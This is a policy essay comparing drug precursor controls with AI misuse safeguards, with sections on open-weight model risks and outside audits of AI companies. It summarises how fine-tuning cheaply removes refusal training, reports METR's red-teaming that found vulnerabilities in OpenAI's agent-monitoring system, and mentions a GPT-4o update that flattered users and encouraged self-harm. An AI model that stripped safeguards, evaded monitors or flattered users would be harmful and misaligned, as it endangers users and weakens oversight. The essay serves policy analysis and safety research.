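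According to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Report Assesses State Approaches to Control Pseudoephedrine*, tracking helped shops enforce the limits but didn't reduce laboratory incidents. Tennessee chose tracking over a stricter prescription rule in 2011, and its Comptroller later reported that small laboratories were still common in the state.

In Texas, the tracking system blocked purchases of about 82,000 boxes, according to Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013). It is hard to tell how much diversion this prevented. Some of the blocked buyers may have exceeded the limit by accident during a long cold, and some illegal buyers may have sent a friend instead. AI providers should be equally careful with counts of blocked requests, because a blocked user may succeed from another account.

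In 2005, Queensland, Australia, introduced a linked system for recording pseudoephedrine sales. Detections of laboratories fell slightly at first, then rose once 90 per cent of pharmacies had joined. Police may have used the records to find more laboratories, in which case the system was helping even as detections rose. But another study found no significant change in arrests for production, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

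#### Prescription rules in Oregon and Mississippi

Oregon required a prescription for pseudoephedrine from July 2006, and Mississippi did the same from July 2010. A prescription rule makes group purchasing harder because each buyer the organiser recruits needs a doctor's approval as well as an identity card.

In Mississippi, laboratory incidents fell by 50 per cent in one study and 77 per cent in another. Oregon's rule had no measurable effect, probably because the state had few laboratories left to close. Incidents there had already fallen by 47 per cent after the state tightened its rules for shops in 2005.

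Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, whose study had the larger estimate, compared Mississippi with a "synthetic" version of the state, a statistical estimate of what would have happened without the rule. They found no effect on the price of methamphetamine and concluded that the rule was unlikely to change drug use much, because production could move out of state. (This is not the Cunningham who studied the 1990s controls.)

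People with colds bear much of the burden. A study backed by the medicine industry predicted that a national prescription rule would deter about 60 million people from seeking treatment for colds or allergies. The industry had an interest in a high number, and many of these people could presumably have used a different medicine. Still, a prescription rule burdens every lawful buyer, and it seems to have reduced the number of dangerous laboratories without reducing drug use.

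### Mexico's limits and ban

Mexico tightened its controls while American production was moving there. In November 2005, it began limiting pseudoephedrine imports to what lawful users needed. In March 2007, authorities shut down Unimed Pharm Chem de México, a company they accused of importing pseudoephedrine with falsified permits, and seized more than $200 million in cash. Mexico then required prescriptions for pseudoephedrine, and in July 2008 it banned both pseudoephedrine and ephedrine.

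Cunningham's team applied the same time-series method to people entering treatment for methamphetamine use on both sides of the border.

| Control | Change in Mexico | Change in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Import limits, November 2005 | Down 12 per cent | Down 11 per cent |
| Company closure, March 2007 | Down 56 per cent | Down 48 per cent |
| Prescription rule, September 2007 | No significant change | No significant change |
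| Ban, July 2008 | Down 15 per cent | No significant change |

The effect of the import limits lasted about a year. The fall in treatment after the company closed continued into 2008. The share of Americans who reported using methamphetamine in the past year also fell by 35 per cent. Some of that effect had worn off by 2013, but use was still below its earlier level when the data ended in 2014.

The closure of one company therefore had a much larger measured effect than a national ban. This may be partly because the company had supplied a large share of the illegal market, so less remained for the ban to stop. Producers had also begun to use other starting materials, which the ban didn't cover. The chemical composition of methamphetamine seized by American police changed after Mexico's controls, which supports this explanation.

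Giommoni (2024) is more cautious about the whole series of studies. He argues that Cunningham's team sometimes assumed too readily when a control would take effect, and neglected other explanations for sudden changes in the market. He also notes that similar controls had quite different effects. These criticisms are fairly strong in the case of Mexico, where several controls were introduced within a three-year period.

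#### The later recovery

Methamphetamine eventually became plentiful again in the United States. Reason's *Congress Restricted Access to Allergy Pills* cites a US drug intelligence assessment, first reported by The New York Times, which described Mexican traffickers as easily getting around the import restrictions. Methamphetamine had reached its highest purity and lowest price in the United States since 2005.

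Hospital stays followed a similar pattern. *Evaluation of Amphetamine-Related Hospitalizations and Associated Clinical Outcomes and Costs* gives national estimates of 83,873 amphetamine-related stays in 2005, 55,447 in 2008 and 206,180 in 2015. The number fell by a third while Mexico was tightening its controls, then nearly quadrupled by 2015.

This recovery is hard to reconcile with the survey evidence that use stayed low until 2014. Fewer people may have used methamphetamine, but those who did may have used more of it or used it with other drugs. Household surveys also tend to miss heavy users. The hospital figures may be the better guide to serious harm, but they include other amphetamines, and nearly two-thirds of the patients in 2015 had also taken another substance.

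Mexico's controls may also have pushed some production back to the United States, where laboratory incidents began to rise again at about the time Mexican producers were losing access to pseudoephedrine. Group purchasing would have become more attractive as that supply shrank.

### Longer shortages of heroin and cocaine

Controls on chemicals for heroin and cocaine seem to have had longer effects. After the 1989 Act, the price of heroin in America rose by 93 per cent, its purity fell by 40 per cent, and the shortage lasted two to five years.

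The most striking result concerns cocaine. The 1989 Act covered potassium permanganate, but in the early 2000s American production and exports of a close substitute, sodium permanganate, rose sharply. DEA added it to List II in December 2006. Cunningham's team found that the price of cocaine then doubled and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32 per cent. These effects had barely faded when the studies ended five to eight years later.

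Giommoni and colleagues think methamphetamine recovers faster because its producers can move more easily and have more alternative chemicals than producers of heroin and cocaine. This fits the general pattern, but the cocaine result is large enough to need more support. The review proposes a test and calls for researchers to carry it out. All cocaine comes from South America, so if the American control disrupted production, other countries should have had a shortage at the same time.

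### What a study of one country can miss

Canada introduced new controls on methamphetamine precursors in stages in 2003 and 2004. The purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose by about 16 percentage points after the first stage and about 14 after the second. One explanation is that large Mexican producers replaced smaller ones that had depended on Canadian chemicals. A study of Canada alone would have missed the rise in purity.

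In Canada, hospital admissions related to methamphetamine rose by about 20 per cent after each of the last two stages of the controls. There is little sign that the controls helped there either, though they might not have caused the increases.

The Czech Republic had a similar problem when it restricted sales of medicines containing pseudoephedrine in 2009. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no fall in arrests or in intoxications that needed hospital care. It suggested that organised groups had taken over and were obtaining medicines from neighbouring countries with weaker rules.

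Displacement can also distort comparisons between places. Suppose a state passes a law and loses ten laboratories, but five of them move to a neighbouring state without such a law. A researcher comparing the two states will see a fall of ten in one and a rise of five in the other, and may credit the law with removing 15 laboratories when the real reduction is five. Cunningham's team checked for displacement from Oregon and Mississippi and found no change in nearby states, apart from two that had introduced their own controls, so those results are fairly safe from this error.

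Comparisons of drug use between states can instead miss a control's effect. If every state buys from the same Mexican producers, a control that raises those producers' costs will affect all the states equally, so comparing them will show no difference. The best designs measure outcomes on both sides of a border, as Cunningham's team did for Mexico and Texas. An AI provider that counts misuse only on its own service can also be misled, because a fall may mean that people have moved to a competitor.

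### Fentanyl precursors

Fentanyl is the hardest case for precursor control and has the least evidence. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) timeline of international listings includes at least seven fentanyl precursors added since 2014. New listings have repeatedly followed changes in what illegal laboratories use.

In its precursors report for 2023, INCB described two ways producers evade the lists of controlled chemicals. They replace a controlled chemical with an uncontrolled one, such as a designer precursor, or recover precursors from lawful products outside the convention's scope.

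#### Listing whole families

Governments can respond by controlling a family of related chemicals at once, including ones nobody has used yet. China did this for finished drugs in 2019, when it controlled fentanyl-related substances as a class. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* reports that production for the American market is now concentrated in Mexico, while China and India are the main sources of the precursors. The class-wide rule seems to have worked against the products it covered, but production moved to another country and trade moved to chemicals earlier in the supply chain.

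The UN's 2024 listings extended the idea to precursors. According to INCB, they covered two individual fentanyl precursors and 16 designer precursors used for amphetamines and ecstasy, grouped into two series of closely related substances.

Listing a whole family of chemicals places little burden on legitimate business when none of them has a lawful use. It is much harder to justify when the family includes ordinary industrial chemicals, because one broad definition could force thousands of innocent companies to register. For those families, INCB offers lighter tools. It gives governments a list of possible substitutes to watch for, and they can use its systems to give advance notice of exports of some chemicals that are not on the convention's lists.

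#### An intercepted shipment

In one of these systems, the exporting country announces a planned shipment, and the importing country can object before it leaves. Mishra (2026) reports in UN News that authorities used the system in March 2025 to prevent the diversion of three tons of a fentanyl precursor. INCB estimated that the shipment could have produced between 700 million and 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses.

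This is good evidence that advance notice can stop a particular shipment. But the buyers may have found another supplier, so the world may not have had 1.6 billion fewer doses. The system is most useful when the exporter declares the chemical honestly and the importing country checks the buyer.

#### Front companies and online sellers

Much of the trade involves companies that appear to be ordinary businesses. DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* states that Mexican cartels obtain precursors and pill presses from companies in China. Buyers pay by electronic transfer or virtual currency, according to GAO, and some sellers advertise online. In testimony to the US Senate, Felbab-Brown, a researcher on organised crime, discussed action against websites that sell precursors to Mexican criminal groups.

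A front company is a business set up to hide who is buying or selling. It is useful because a new company has no bad record. If the authorities close it, the owners can register another, which costs much less than building a new laboratory.

There is some evidence of this kind of movement. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), from a research institute at the University of Virginia, found that the total volume of shipments had been broadly stable since 2020, but the routes, intermediary countries and sending companies had changed dramatically. Ordinary buyers also change suppliers. New names alone don't prove that the senders were front companies, but they do limit what officials can learn from a list of past violators.

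#### Recent evidence of a shortage

DEA thinks the controls are having an effect. The fentanyl powder it tested averaged 11.36 per cent purity in its 2025 assessment, down from 19.2 per cent a year earlier, according to Filter's *DEA Annual Report* (2025). Dailyfly's *DEA Report Finds Fentanyl Purity Falling, But no Less Dangerous* quotes DEA's explanation that many producers in Mexico had trouble getting key precursors. Some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling controlled chemicals abroad as China added more chemicals to its lists.

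Overdose deaths were falling too. In October 2024, US health officials reported a decline for the eleventh month in a row, though more than 80,000 people a year were still dying (DEA, 2025).

These facts fit a precursor shortage, and DEA may well be right. But nobody has yet compared them with an estimate of what would have happened without the listings. Dealers were also mixing fentanyl with animal tranquillisers, which lowers its purity whether or not precursors are scarce. Better treatment and wider use of overdose-reversal medicine could also reduce deaths. Lower purity doesn't necessarily make the drug safer, because users know less about what they are taking.

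The stable trade volume doesn't rule out a shortage either, because total shipments can stay level while one essential chemical becomes hard to find. It is reasonable to conclude that the recent listings have made production harder, but too early to say by how much or for how long. The experience with methamphetamine is a reason to expect producers to adapt.

### Which controls worked most often

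Giommoni and colleagues judged five of ten wholesale controls effective, compared with seven of 25 retail controls. They also judged both company closures effective.

This comparison is only rough, because "effective" covers very different outcomes. Several of the American retail controls counted as effective because they reduced the number of laboratories, while some wholesale controls also reduced hospital admissions. Researchers probably studied the two company closures because they were so dramatic, and closing a minor supplier might achieve nothing. The review also couldn't determine how strictly governments had enforced each control, or which part of it mattered.

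Even so, the results support finding the few suppliers that matter most rather than adding small burdens for every customer. For AI, this would mean concentrating on large reseller networks before lowering everyone's usage limits. However, a reseller network may be easier to replace than a chemical company, because its operators can open new accounts when a provider bans the old ones.

Theft is the least studied diversion route because researchers couldn't separate the effect of moving medicines behind the counter from the effects of other restrictions, which states usually introduced at about the same time.

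| Diversion route | Example | Control it defeated | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | The Mexican company accused of using falsified import permits | Import permits that officials accepted as genuine | One major case, with large effects when the company closed |
| Front company | New sending companies in the precursor trade with Mexico | Registration and checks on a company's past | Suggestive, since lawful traders change too |
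| Small repeated purchases | Groups buying cold medicine within the legal limit | Limits for each buyer, even with electronic tracking | Fairly strong, from GAO and Tennessee |
| Theft | Medicine taken from open shelves, or the loads that went missing from Taminco's shipments | Identity checks and sales limits, which apply only when there is a sale | Weak on how much theft matters |
| Unlisted substitute | Tablets in the 1990s, and designer precursors more recently | Lists that name one product or chemical at a time | Strong, with repeated examples since 1989 |
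| Less regulated country | Mexican production after the American shop limits | Controls that apply in one country | Strong for methamphetamine, weaker for heroin and cocaine |

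## Models whose weights are public

Closing a single chemical company could cause a shortage because traffickers needed a steady supply of its product. Public model weights are different because someone who has downloaded them no longer needs the developer.

### What stops working after the download

Requests to a downloaded model never reach the developer, so it can't monitor them or ban the user. The developer can supply a classifier with the weights, but the user can leave it switched off. Vetting people before they download the model helps a little more, but only until one approved person shares a copy.

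When a developer publishes a model's weights, the most serious loss is the ability to recall the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

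The developer still decides whether to release the weights, what the model learns in training, how hard it is to retrain, and what the licence allows. It makes nearly all its choices before release, so mistakes are hard to correct. The companies that distribute or run the model also have some control.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company considered two questions before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. The first was whether a malicious group could fine-tune the larger model to reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

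*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI estimated these risks by acting as a malicious group itself. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build a similar model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own methods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, they brought refusals close to zero without much loss of general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions and similar sources.

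The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

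In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Most of its failures had little to do with security knowledge and came from problems such as poor time management and abandoning promising approaches.

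OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss could not reach the company's High capability threshold and that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. It then released gpt-oss.

This is a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, because a serious attacker won't leave the refusals in place. But the result could be too high or too low. The team did not retrain the rival open models, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. Its training sets were small and its tools fairly basic, so a determined group might have got more out of the model. Other people will also build better tools for the same weights later, and no test before release can fully anticipate them.

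Few developers seem to have done anything similar. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, and only the documentation for gpt-oss covered tests of this kind. Some of the other developers may have run tests without publishing them.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched a large collection of training documents for terms associated with biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8 per cent of the main collection. In the final stage of training, a milder version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the stricter one removed. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to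 train the model.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on filtered and unfiltered data. To avoid creating a hazard, they tested the models on harmless biology related to weapons. On the harder version of this test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their other abilities showed no decline.

Filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after the main training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the safeguards added later.

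A filtered model is an attempt to meet the DEA's standard for exempt mixtures, that nobody can readily recover the dangerous ingredient.

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data only partly protects the model once its weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of further training is not very much, and their own attacks took about 17 hours on two powerful processors. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material, since the research dataset and tests they borrowed cost over $200,000 to make. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it. A model can also use documents that someone gives it on a subject it knows nothing about, and none of the defences in the study withstood a combination of attacks.

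OpenAI had less success with a weaker form of filtering. It roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full datasets. Half the data may have been enough.

Filtering is also poorly suited to some kinds of harm. It seems to work for precise scientific facts, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to follow harmful instructions. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a filtered model would probably be worse at finding flaws its owner wants to fix. Similarly, a model trained without any material on viruses would be less useful to a vaccine laboratory.

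### Resistance to retraining

Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that removing a dangerous ability from a trained model remained technically elusive. Results from 2026 are no more encouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored the models' help with harmful requests from 0 to 1, and excluded any attack that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it.

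One defence reduced the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18 per cent on the general knowledge test, compared with 45 per cent for the ordinary version, a loss few developers would accept. Most of the models were small, although early tests on two larger ones gave similar results. Hossain and colleagues studied refusals rather than missing knowledge, so their findings don't contradict the work on filtering.

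Removing refusals is also quick and cheap. Casper and colleagues found that developers of a defence often report that it survives thousands of training steps, but outside testers usually defeat even the best defences within several hundred. Even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200. Many users don't need to remove refusals themselves, because thousands of modified text models are already in circulation.

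A developer should assume that someone will remove a model's refusal training soon after the weights are released. The training can still prevent casual misuse by people who use the unmodified model, but it is a weak reason to publish a model that would be dangerous without it.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own API, then publishes the weights after observing how people use it for a time. If people find an unexpected dangerous use before then, the developer can still change the model or keep the weights private.

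Two Chinese companies tried versions of this in 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking abilities. TechInformed reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot has since released the weights. The planned eleven-day gap was long enough for a quick test but too short to observe projects that take weeks or months.

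Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. In August, it gave the model only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October, *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, described GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for cybersecurity. The weights were public by then, so defenders had a head start of at most about two months.

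The basic weakness of staged release is that a patient misuser can wait for the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting people fine-tune the hosted model during the trial, and argue that misusers would have little reason to disguise their activity if the weights were going to be released anyway. But misusers would also have little reason to take part. The trial is better at revealing accidents, common misuse and weaknesses that honest testers can find.

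Developers could make the trial more useful by announcing in advance which findings would delay or cancel the release. Otherwise, a company that has promised the weights by a certain date will be tempted to explain away whatever it finds.

### Licences and hosting companies

Like other contract terms, a licence does little to stop a criminal. It has more effect on businesses, which have money and a reputation to lose. It could, for example, require any company that offers the model to the public to monitor its use for signs of misuse.

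Many people use open models through a hosting company, because the largest models need expensive hardware. The company receives their requests and can restore most of the safeguards that the developer lost. Someone who wants to misuse a model but has little money or technical skill might have to go through such a company. This advantage fades as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

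Hugging Face, the largest download platform for models, can struggle to find and remove those that break its rules, because it hosts so many and receives perhaps thousands more each day. Casper and colleagues describe methods for identifying which model another was derived from, which could help to enforce licences. But applying the current methods to a whole platform would take millions of comparisons, and common modifications can erase the hidden marks that some developers put in their models. Removing a dangerous model from a popular platform still makes it harder to find, even though existing copies remain.

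### How far open models are behind

The best open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. The estimates depend on the test and the date.

| Source | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

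The July figure comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the open models seemed to be catching up. Epoch AI's October figure suggests that they may not have come closer since, but it uses a different index and a newer model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

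Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months can also obscure a large difference in ability. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest advances in hacking that AISI had ever measured. Kimi K3 came out three months later, and in the joint British and American test it failed to take control of the target program in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

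Open models are cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, and would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 or $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker who can afford many more attempts may partly make up for an open model's lower ability.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss reflects the marginal-risk argument, that a release adds risk only if it gives people something they can't already obtain. For example, if three open models can already answer a dangerous question, releasing a fourth that can answer it adds little risk.

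The argument holds for a single release but can fail over several. Suppose experts consider an open model dangerous if it scores 60 on some test, and the best one so far scores 45. If five developers in turn each release a model that scores three points higher than the last, the fifth model scores 60, although no developer made more than a small difference. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering a model's absolute risk.

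People also apply marginal risk to closed models, and draw opposite conclusions from it.

Strict API controls are arguably pointless once an open model can do the same thing. Misusers will switch to the open model, much as drug makers switched to unlisted chemicals, while honest customers still face refusals and identity checks. There is good evidence that open models can now do serious work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Blocking this kind of task in an API may now prevent less harm than it did a year ago.

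Controls still give defenders time and deter less capable people. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Organisations can fix many flaws in four months, but only if they use the time.

API controls may even help maintain the gap. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because its developer, Moonshot, trained it partly on Claude's answers, and Claude's classifiers had blocked the advanced offensive ones. If so, the classifiers kept those skills from an open model as well as from Claude's own users. This is only a theory, and Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than Z.ai, which reported that its GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws.

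The first conclusion is stronger for abilities that open models have had for a while, and the second is stronger for abilities that no open model has yet. A provider could therefore compare its model regularly with the best open one and relax blocks on tasks that both do equally well. It should be slower to give up monitoring, because many misusers will stay with a familiar app even when a better choice exists, and using a hosted model leaves evidence that running a private copy does not.

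### The case for openness

Privacy is one of the best reasons to publish weights. A clinic can then run the model on its own computers and keep its records in the building, so it doesn't have to trust a provider's promise to delete them.

Open weights also make some research possible. Scientists need them to study a model's internal activity, and AISI needs them for some of its own safety work. When DeepSeek released R1, independent researchers could examine a model close to the frontier without asking a company's permission. Researchers also value a model that stays the same. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that some AI researchers continued to use GLM-5.2 for weeks after its release partly because nobody could roll it back.

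Open models also help small companies compete. A small company can build on an open model without paying a large rival for every request, and can adapt it to a language or trade that the rival has neglected. The company also depends less on foreign governments. When the US directive of June 2026 took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, a business that ran an open model on its own servers could keep working.

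Defenders can use open models as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

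Papadatos is probably right about hospitals in the short term, but that is an argument for delaying the release of certain abilities. Most of the benefits of openness don't depend on those abilities. A clinic that summarises patient records doesn't need a model that can break into networks. The difficult cases are safety research, which is most useful on the strongest models, and independence, which is worth less if open models fall far behind. Publishing only less capable models, as Toh and Jain propose, would protect most of the benefits but leave the strongest models with a few companies.

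### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has lighter rules for open models unless they present systemic risk. If a developer publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, it doesn't have to prepare the technical documents that other developers must give regulators and business customers. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a custom licence that restricts how people use it may not qualify for the exemption.

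The exemption doesn't apply when a model presents systemic risk. The developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model, including testing the model against attacks, assessing and reducing the risks, and reporting serious incidents. The Act doesn't forbid publishing the weights. But a developer can do little to reduce the risk from copies it no longer controls, so in practice it has to do most of this work before release.

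By contrast, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly did not cover open ones at first, according to The Next Web.

The Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations could miss some important open models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and DeepSeek trained V3.2 with 4.2 × 10²⁴. Both were among the leading open models when they came out. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach, but designating an open model would have little effect once its weights were public.

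## Checking that the controls work

A company can describe good safeguards and then fail to apply them, as the drug wholesaler Masters did when its staff cleared flagged orders without investigating. The DEA has several ways to detect such failures at a chemical company. Outsiders have far fewer ways to check an AI provider, and most of the recent checks have examined the models' behaviour rather than the customers'.

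### DEA inspections and sanctions

DEA inspects the premises for every new List I application, even if the company already holds another registration or has passed an earlier inspection, according to the DEA manual. Investigators collect lists of suppliers and customers, review the company's other licences and ask what it plans to do with the chemical. When deciding whether to approve a distributor, DEA considers the distributor's controls against diversion, compliance with the law, any convictions involving drugs or chemicals, experience and anything else relevant to public health and safety.

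According to Howery, investigators return unannounced to review the company's records and check whether it follows its own written procedures. These visits matter because a new company has few sales to examine, so DEA must at first rely mostly on the company's promises.

DEA can refuse an application, or suspend or revoke a registration. Grounds for revocation include a false statement on the application, a felony conviction involving drugs or List I chemicals, and the loss of a state licence. DEA can also act if a company's registration is against the public interest, which lets it remove a careless seller that hasn't committed a crime. Some companies surrender their registration when DEA investigates them. If a company won't, DEA can order it to show why it should stay registered.

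Courts can also impose a civil fine on a company that negligently fails to keep a required record or make a required report. Supplying a List I chemical with reasonable cause to expect that it will be diverted is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

The system has gaps. Up to five years can pass between routine inspections, and a business that handles only List II chemicals has no registration to lose. Punishment can also be slow, as it was for Taminco. Still, a chemical company knows that an official may one day check its records against its promises. AI providers, by contrast, don't seem to face any routine inspection of how they vet customers.

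### Test purchases

A company's files show only what its staff recorded, so inspectors can also make test purchases to see what staff do when they think a customer is real. To check compliance with the EU's rules on explosives precursors, for example, an inspector could pose as a hairdresser, order far more of a restricted chemical than a salon would need, and see whether the trader asks for identification and questions the intended use.

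GAO has run tests like this on radioactive materials, which someone could combine with explosives to make a "dirty bomb". It reported in 2016 that it had set up three sham companies and applied for a licence for each. One of the three applications succeeded. Using that licence and an altered copy, GAO's investigators got two sellers to agree to supply material. Together, the two orders would have put the material in a more dangerous category than the licence allowed. GAO reported in 2022 that it had used forged licences to buy material from two sellers. Its investigators refused the deliveries.

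Three applications are too few to estimate how often regulators approve a sham company, but the tests did expose a weakness in the rules. Sellers of smaller quantities didn't have to confirm a licence with the office that issued it. An ordinary inspection could easily have missed this, because a seller that accepted a forged licence might have followed every rule.

### METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

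METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published two reviews in October 2026 that show how much an outside reviewer's conclusions depend on the access they are given. Both reviews concerned risks from the models themselves, such as an AI agent acting against its developer's wishes, and neither tested how a company vets its customers.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own internal agents. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the review. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

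This was at least as thorough as many regulatory inspections, but OpenAI had agreed to it and METR couldn't order any changes. The exercise covered the system only as it stood on 21 July, and METR published its account three months later. OpenAI has since said it fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. METR hasn't evaluated the fixes, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026).

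The other review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was much lighter. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models had limited abilities. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

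Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text. A right of veto is still a problem, because the public may never hear about reviews that a company blocks.

METR had better terms for a third review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and could redact only non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. A review of customer vetting could use the same terms, since application files contain personal details that the reviewer shouldn't publish.

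Safeguards against misuse need this kind of scrutiny too. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. Depending on the cause, regularly testing the classifiers with requests that should trigger them might have revealed the gap much sooner.

### What companies commit to prove

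Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18.

No company proved that its safeguards against misuse met its own thresholds. The highest score on this point was 25 per cent. The companies set almost no measurable targets, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. OpenAI's framework lists restricting access to vetted users as a goal, but it specifies no limit on mistaken approvals.

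Only OpenAI and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, described any process for outsiders to verify these safeguards, and both kept it optional. Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. That kind of review could have caught Masters, but would not catch a company that carefully follows weak procedures. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

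These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises in its framework. They are also a year old. OpenAI has since published detailed refusal rates for Astra and let SecureBio test the model's biology safeguards. But refusal rates are weak evidence of whether a company approves the right customers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to publish comparable figures on vetting.

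### Who can inspect or fine an AI company

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

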